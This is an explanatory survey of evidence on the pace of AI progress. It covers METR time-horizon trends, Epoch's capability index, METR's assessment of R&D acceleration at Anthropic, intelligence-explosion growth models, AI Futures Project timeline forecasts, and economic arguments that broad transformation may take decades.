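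Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is also doubled, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

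The scale is also uneven. The statistician William Fithian shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks taking people between about two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model that improves slightly can therefore jump from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, whereas going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder. The best models passed through the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of their rapid growth in those years may be an artefact of the scale. The easy stretch can't explain all the growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour in early 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours roughly a year later, a doubling every hundred days or so.

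### Has progress accelerated?

Time horizons are measured on one collection of tasks, so a second measure is a useful check. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Averaging the scores would not work, because a model that scores 40% on a very hard test may be better than one that scores 90% on an easy test. Developers also stop using old tests once models get nearly everything right, so the oldest and newest models have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks.

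Exam boards face the same difficulty when pupils sit different papers, and statisticians handle it with item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built to be comparable with the main one. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is b, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, so two models can be compared through tests that each shares with other models. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

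In April 2026, Epoch tested whether progress had accelerated since 2023 on four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling would appear as a straight line and acceleration would mean that the doubling time was shrinking. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted later results that were not used in the fit. It then added one more result to the early data and repeated the test. A curve that fits the random variation in past data will usually predict badly, so this test is stricter than checking which curve best fits the complete data.

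On three of the four measures, curves that allowed for acceleration did better than a single straight line. The best description was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The data also can't reliably distinguish a one-time switch to a faster line from a curve that keeps getting steeper, though the two have very different implications.

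WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained their models for. The result could mean that progress has accelerated mainly in areas that companies have targeted. It could also be due to limited data, since Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

Calling AI progress "faster" assumes a scale with equal steps, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 may not represent as much improvement as the next 20. This is a good reason to distrust exact multiples, but a weaker reason to doubt a change of pace that appears on several differently built scales. The lack of equal steps also makes it harder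 to control the pace of AI, because a legal limit on how much capability may rise in a year, which Ord has suggested, would need a unit that developers and governments could agree on.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public tests show how good models are, but not why they are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines both questions from inside a frontier developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

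METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, on tasks with clear instructions and clear measures of success. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny lists several estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
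| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same figures for the last two rows. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Adding those models would then distort the result, and 1.9 would be the better figure for Anthropic.

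Much of the acceleration also can't be seen in released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at those models could see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 times to 1.9 only with newer, unreleased models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in the rate of progress, not of Anthropic's research. If the rate has risen from 1 to 2, AI has added 0.8, and the rate without its help would be about 1.2. If the rate has risen only to 1.4, AI has added about 0.3.

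People still direct the work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon, and METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding progress back. In response, several forecasters moved their timelines earlier.

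The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it also includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

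METR disclosed other weaknesses. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

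The case that progress at Anthropic has sped up is fairly strong, since even the lowest published estimate is above 1. The case for the 80% figure is much weaker, because outsiders have to rely on METR's word. METR does appear willing to contradict Anthropic, its host, since it judged that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

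### What the tests leave out

As models improve, the tests become too easy to measure them well. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and when a model completes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the longest tasks in the set. A few lucky or unlucky runs can then move the estimate by many hours, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. In May 2026, METR began warning that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. AECI has a similar weakness, because the benchmarks it uses also have fewer and fewer questions that are hard for models.

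Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them. Paying several experts to spend a month on one task is expensive, and many would give up. METR's January set included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only five of them had measured human times.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from November 20, is METR's latest attempt to solve this. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some require the kind of judgement that research depends on. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring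 philosophical arguments.

These results fit how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as it can with code and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Immediate checking makes a skill easy both to train and to test, so benchmarks tend to contain the tasks on which AI is improving fastest.

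Ordinary work is also messier than a benchmark. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its performance drops substantially when people judge the whole work instead of a program checking the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the horizons implied by the benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from Capabilities Index scores, not from direct METR measurements.

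Even a 33-fold gap need not mean a long delay if horizons in real work grow as quickly as horizons on benchmarks. The gap is about five doublings, which would take 15 months on the fast trend and less than three years on the slow one. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, so the gap was widening.

None of these measurements cover physical work. METR's tasks all take place on a computer, and the measures on which Epoch found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. Neither group's results can be used to predict when HLMI will arrive, because HLMI also depends on robots. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A skill whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than the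 one for software is about ten doublings behind. If its horizon grew as fast as the one for software has, it would reach today's software horizon in two and a half to five and a half years, but METR's tests provide no evidence that robots are improving that fast.

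## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Extending the time-horizon trend gives a date, but it doesn't explain what drives progress or whether those causes will last. Other forecasters model the causes: how much computing power developers can buy, how quickly they find better algorithms and, in newer models, how much of the research AI does itself. If AI speeds up AI research enough, years of progress could happen in months.

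### Forecasting from the human brain

The earliest of these models compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000, and both predicted the late 2020s.

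Ajeya Cotra developed the idea in a 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a human brain, and when developers would have that much. The second estimate uses effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute.

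Suppose transformative AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far. If budgets grow by 50% a year, chips give 30% more computation per dollar each year, and algorithms become 30% more efficient each year, effective compute is multiplied by 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.5, each year and reaches the target in ten years. If algorithms instead become three times as efficient each year, effective compute reaches the target in just over five years. The forecast therefore depends as much on the growth rates as on the comparison with the brain.

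Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2050, or 2053 according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would help with its own development. His model divides AI research into tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating them all. Research speeds up as AI takes over more tasks. Including this speedup brought the median forward by about ten years, to the early 2040s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

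Even these dates now look late to many forecasters. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Cotra and Davidson expected, and with updated figures Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten argues that the comparison with the brain, which seemed the most speculative part, has nevertheless held up well. The AI Futures Project has since replaced that comparison with benchmarks, and estimates the effective compute a milestone needs by extending trends in what models can do.

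### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described the main idea in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines a version that needs only better software. Each round of improvement could be quick, because a company can deploy improved software almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

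Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the usual equation for this loop to a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

proportional growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. They partly duplicate each other's work, so with λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers produce progress only 1.6 times as fast. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

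Now suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives

proportional growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

As A rises, its growth rate increases if λ/β is greater than 1, decreases if it is less than 1, and stays constant if it equals 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so the effects of small differences in λ soon compound. The table assumes that β = 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

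| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | the same | 1.23 times |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold | under 3 years | 5 years | 15 years |

A λ of 1.2 is convenient for the comparison but unrealistic, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. A ratio of 1.2 could also come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Growth would still speed up, but more gradually, with each doubling taking 0.93 times as long as the last.

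The best available estimates put the ratio above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. However, the data are limited and the estimates are highly uncertain. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed earlier estimates and judged that returns might be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence was inconclusive.

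Taken literally, the equation makes A infinite at a fixed date if the ratio is above 1. With λ = 1.2 in the table, all the remaining doublings, however many, would happen within the first three years and ten months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen; the equation could describe progress well for a while and then fail as AI approached some limit. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without A becoming infinite at a fixed date. Which of these happens depends on the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. If that time has a minimum, A cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however large the gain in each generation. To keep reducing the generation time, developers would have to drastically shorten training runs, which can now take three months or more, or find ways to improve a model without retraining it.

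A also measures efficiency, not intelligence. Software a thousand times as efficient can run a thousand times as many copies of an AI researcher, but the equation doesn't measure whether any of them has better ideas. Ord therefore treats this kind of model as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI cleverer.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project combines the loop with measured trends, and its forecasts are probably the most closely watched in the field. Its current model, released in December 2025, has three stages. In the first, which ends with the Automated Coder, AI learns to automate coding. The original version adjusted METR's time-horizon trend for slower growth in computing power, help from AI, and the possibility that each doubling is easier than the last.

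In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's taste. In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves until it reaches TED-AI and then superintelligence, or until progress stalls.

The group runs the model many times with different values for its assumptions to get a range of dates. Some values come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. In the model's median case in December 2025, improvements in research taste did not form a self-sustaining loop. After full automation, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the runs the doublings got faster, so the model could produce either a months-long explosion or a fizzle.

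The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. The model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, in 2027 or 2028. A physicist who writes as titotal objected that a model should have a strong conceptual justification or match existing data before anyone acts on it, and that this one met neither condition. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group answered that it had never asked people to trust the model completely. Lifland had departed from its result, giving a median of 2030 rather than the model's December 2028.

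The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, and little of the change came from new evidence. In the version with the five-year delay, about two years came from lowering the estimate of AI's effect on research before full automation, because the old model only partly accounted for ideas getting harder to find and also contained a bug. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another year. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added one more, and other revised estimates added the last.

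| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mainly from new results. The AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings his date for an Automated Coder about six months closer.

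Nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other measures in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One is the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that uplift would be about 20 when the Automated Coder arrived. The part above 1 would therefore take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which puts the arrival in May 2028. All three measures gave similar dates in the full model, which made the group somewhat more confident, though Lifland's 80% interval still ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

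### The November 2026 forecast

Less than three months later, the group moved its forecast dates much earlier because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that every forecaster in the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

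By METR's figures, Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, but would have been only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. The group divided 2 by 1.2 and estimated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. This put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Its own model had implied that this was very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November 2026. The group suggested several possible explanations but could not settle on one. Meanwhile it forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several other ways:

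| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend AI's growing contribution to research per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
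| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them depend on data from Anthropic, and an unusual few months at one company could bias them all in the same direction. The third method, for example, uses Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues also report, for the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, but five months is a short basis for a trend, and AI probably took over the easiest tasks first.

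The last method is the most fragile. In 10,000 runs of Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than 400 would have matched METR's estimate. Those runs have assumptions that produce early, rapid automation, so they also produce an early superhuman researcher. Keeping only the matching runs is a sound way to learn from surprising evidence if the model is basically right and only its input values were wrong, but the surprise is also a reason to think the model itself is wrong. When the group also required the runs to show a modest speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

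Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed development.

### Experiments need computing power

The most disputed part of the loop is how far research depends on computing power as well as labour. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a company that gains a million automated researchers does not gain a million times as many chips. If its chips are already in use, most of the new researchers will have to wait to test their ideas.

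Adding experiment compute to the equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose research effort is L^(1−α) · K^α, where L is labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and α is compute's share. If K is fixed, the ratio that decides whether growth speeds up falls from λ/β to (1−α) · λ/β. If λ/β is 1.2, the loop sustains itself only if α is below about 17%. If λ/β is 1.9, the limit is about 47%. Whether the range that Ho and Whitfill found leads to an explosion therefore depends on α.

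This formula also treats K as the number of chips, but better software might let the same chips run more useful experiments. That depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, although researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. Automated researchers might get better at this or concentrate on ideas that need little compute to test. Researchers with good taste also need fewer experiments, because they pick the right ones sooner. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this.

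The dispute matters for whether society can choose the pace of AI. If experiments need ever more computing power, anyone who can limit the supply of chips can also limit how much AI speeds up its own development, but controls on new chips would come too late if software can improve quickly on the chips companies already own.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out only *training* compute as a major cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and considers extra computing power for experiments a likely major cause. If Tadepalli is right, the figure of 1.7 overstates AI labour's contribution, and the AI Futures Project has selected the wrong runs of its model. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but much of its evidence is confidential.

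### Tasks that stay slow

Tasks that AI can't do are another possible bottleneck. If AI does 80% of the work instantly and people take as long as ever over the remaining 20%, research becomes only five times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI must do 90%. The feedback loop can therefore stall on the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest, even if AI does the others instantly.

The usual reply is that AI keeps taking over more of those tasks, and that the loop can continue if this happens fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite modelling from July 2026 that supports this in principle, when AI automates research on chips as well as software, but they note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult. Training time is a similar constraint. Since August, the AI Futures Project's model has included the time needed to train a new system before a better algorithm is useful,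 which makes the fastest intelligence explosions less likely.

### Harder ideas and the case against an explosion

In fields from agriculture to drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. β already includes this effect, so the observation alone does not rule out an explosion. The critics need to show that the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI can increase the supply of researchers.

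In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the loop in which AI speeds up its own development would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He noted that companies use exponentially growing resources to keep progress steady, and suggested that they may need better AI just to maintain their present pace.

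Naam's calculation uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu and colleagues, 2026). In the model, each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%, and the product of the elasticities is the strength of the loop. If a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output improves AI by 0.4%, the strength is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. An initial improvement of 10% then leads to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. Each gain is smaller than the last, but at a strength of 1 the gains would stop shrinking. Naam is in effect claiming that the present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2.

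Wu and colleagues agree that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, but they call their calculation back-of-the-envelope and add that the loops appear to be strengthening. Chan and colleagues cite the same research for a more urgent conclusion, that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. So the two sides disagree more about how quickly the model's values are changing than about its form.

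Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Six weeks later, METR reported that progress at one company had roughly doubled in speed. This weakened Naam's point but did not refute it, because a loop well below the threshold can also speed up progress. The strongest evidence against Naam would be a pace that keeps increasing without extra chips or staff, which nobody has yet shown. Naam accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he still expects AI to advance much faster than almost any other technology. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) similarly argues that self-improvement is real and that at least a year of rapid progress is likely, but that neither will lead to an explosion.

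### How much faster do researchers really work?

Some of the evidence for this feedback loop comes from asking people how much AI helps them, and their estimates may be wrong. In an Anthropic survey from April 2026, staff estimated on average that AI had made them four times as productive at coding. A METR study published in February found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. But earlier METR research found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

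Lifland and colleagues reply that staff may overstate the uplift from AI without overstating how fast it is growing. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If staff had always tripled the true gain, that gain would have grown from about 0.08 to 1, which is still twelvefold. This argument fails if the exaggeration has itself grown, which could easily happen at a company where excitement about AI is rising.

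METR's assessment is less exposed to this problem because it relied partly on benchmark scores, but its estimate of AI's share of the acceleration is still a judgement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that it appeared as Anthropic was preparing to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors might value the company more if they thought its AI was about to improve itself.

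If computing power holds research back, making every employee 1.7 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of less than 1.7. If METR's figures are right, an overall acceleration of 1.7 therefore implies that employees and their AI systems get more than 1.7 times as much done.

### From AI research to everything else

A machine that excels at AI research is not necessarily good at law, medicine or running a business. Tadepalli points out that disagreements about superintelligence mainly concern the step from AI research to other fields, which METR's assessment did not address. METR measured progress in automating AI research, so its report contains no evidence against the view that AI will stall before mastering other fields. The AI Futures Project has described its model's step from research ability to general ability as very rough.

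In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI has advanced very fast wherever a computer can check the answer, and that much of AI research is like this. He has come to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He thinks these automated researchers would then make so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that present models cannot do all white-collar work, partly because they lack basic abilities to learn. His argument therefore requires automated researchers to find a way around that weakness.

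Whether they can may depend on data. An AI system can change training code, run it and see within hours whether the change helped. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. A million automated researchers could propose new drugs within days, but they would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

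## Economic evidence that transformation may take decades

The wait for patients to recover is one example of a more general delay. Once a model can do a task, the economy changes only after companies have built products around that capability, people have learned to use them, and organisations and laws have adjusted. Someone could accept the fastest forecasts for AI research and still expect a change as large as the industrial revolution to take another twenty to fifty years.

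### From a working model to a changed economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, made the best-known case for a slow transformation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect the change to take decades because it has to pass through four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. The measures and obstacles in this table come from slides that Narayanan prepared on the essay, and contract law serves as an illustration.

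| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A model that can analyse contracts | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | A contract-review product | Studies of how much it helps users | Making a capable model reliable |
| Adoption | Lawyers use the product every day | Surveys | Learning to use it well |
| Diffusion | Firms change how they work and charge, and courts change their rules | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs |

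Factory electrification shows how long the last stage can take. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* dates the first factory motors to the 1880s and the large gains to the 1920s. Early buyers often replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The gains came after each machine had its own small motor and owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. That required new production lines, often new buildings, and managers who knew how to run them.

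Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains came only after 1830 (described in the IMF's magazine, 2025). Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to affect its overall growth much.

If AI takes as long as factory electricity did, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the large gains will come in about 2062, or in about 2042 if it takes half as long. Narayanan and Kapoor give no such dates, and two precedents aren't enough to predict how long a third technology will need. But better motors alone could not have removed electricity's delay, because the factories still had to be rebuilt.

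Similar obstacles hold back present-day technology. Hospitals have tried using AI to predict conditions such as sepsis, but the magazine Prospect reports that these systems often failed in critical, real-world use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in 2025, points out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. The guide adds that in fields such as law, competition can cancel out the gains from AI. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, neither is better off and the case may take longer.

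### Why a few slow tasks can hold back an economy

A research team can go no faster than its slowest tasks allow, and economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. Suppose a company installs kitchens, and each kitchen takes 90 hours of design, ordering and paperwork and 10 hours of fitting. In 1,000 hours, its staff can complete ten kitchens. AI then takes over the design, ordering and paperwork, so they need almost no staff time. If each kitchen still needs 10 hours of fitting, the same 1,000 hours now produce 100 kitchens, and further improvements in the AI can't raise output beyond that tenfold increase.

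Even the tenfold gain requires all of Maya's designers to become fitters. If none of them can, the company still has only 100 hours of fitting and still installs ten kitchens, though they cost less to make.

Fitting is what economists call a weak link. A standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however well its other parts worked. Most production is less rigid. Maya's customers might accept a more elaborate design that is quicker to fit, so that extra design work replaces some of the fitting. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, as in the first version of Maya's company. If σ is below 1, every task remains essential.

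Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate the gain from making some tasks completely free. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, and the workers who did them do not move to other tasks, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
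| All work at a computer, about a third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of all work | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, and they cite another economist's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour. At σ = 0.3, free and unlimited cognitive work would make the economy only about a fifth larger. At σ = 0.75 it would more than triple the economy, and at σ = 1 the gain would be infinite. The argument therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists have estimated from earlier machines, none of which could do most office work.

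This result also depends on displaced workers not moving into the remaining tasks. If everyone who did the automated 90% of the work moved to the other 10% and did it equally well, ten times as many people would be doing the scarce tasks, and every figure in the bottom row would be ten times as large. Weak links therefore limit the immediate gain more than the eventual one, but retraining most of a workforce is slow.

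### What growth models predict

In practice, the set of automated tasks keeps growing. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines improve much faster than people do, so most of the benefit comes from automating more tasks. To find out which tasks had been automated and when, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a shaky method that they themselves call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

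They then simulate the future in two ways. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. People in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without this speed-up. In the second, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. As with the research feedback loop, the infinity is not literal, but growth would be extraordinary well before 2060.

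If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth in both simulations eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. On the historical pattern, such permanent weak links make no visible difference for the next 75 years, so nobody can tell from today's growth figures whether they exist.

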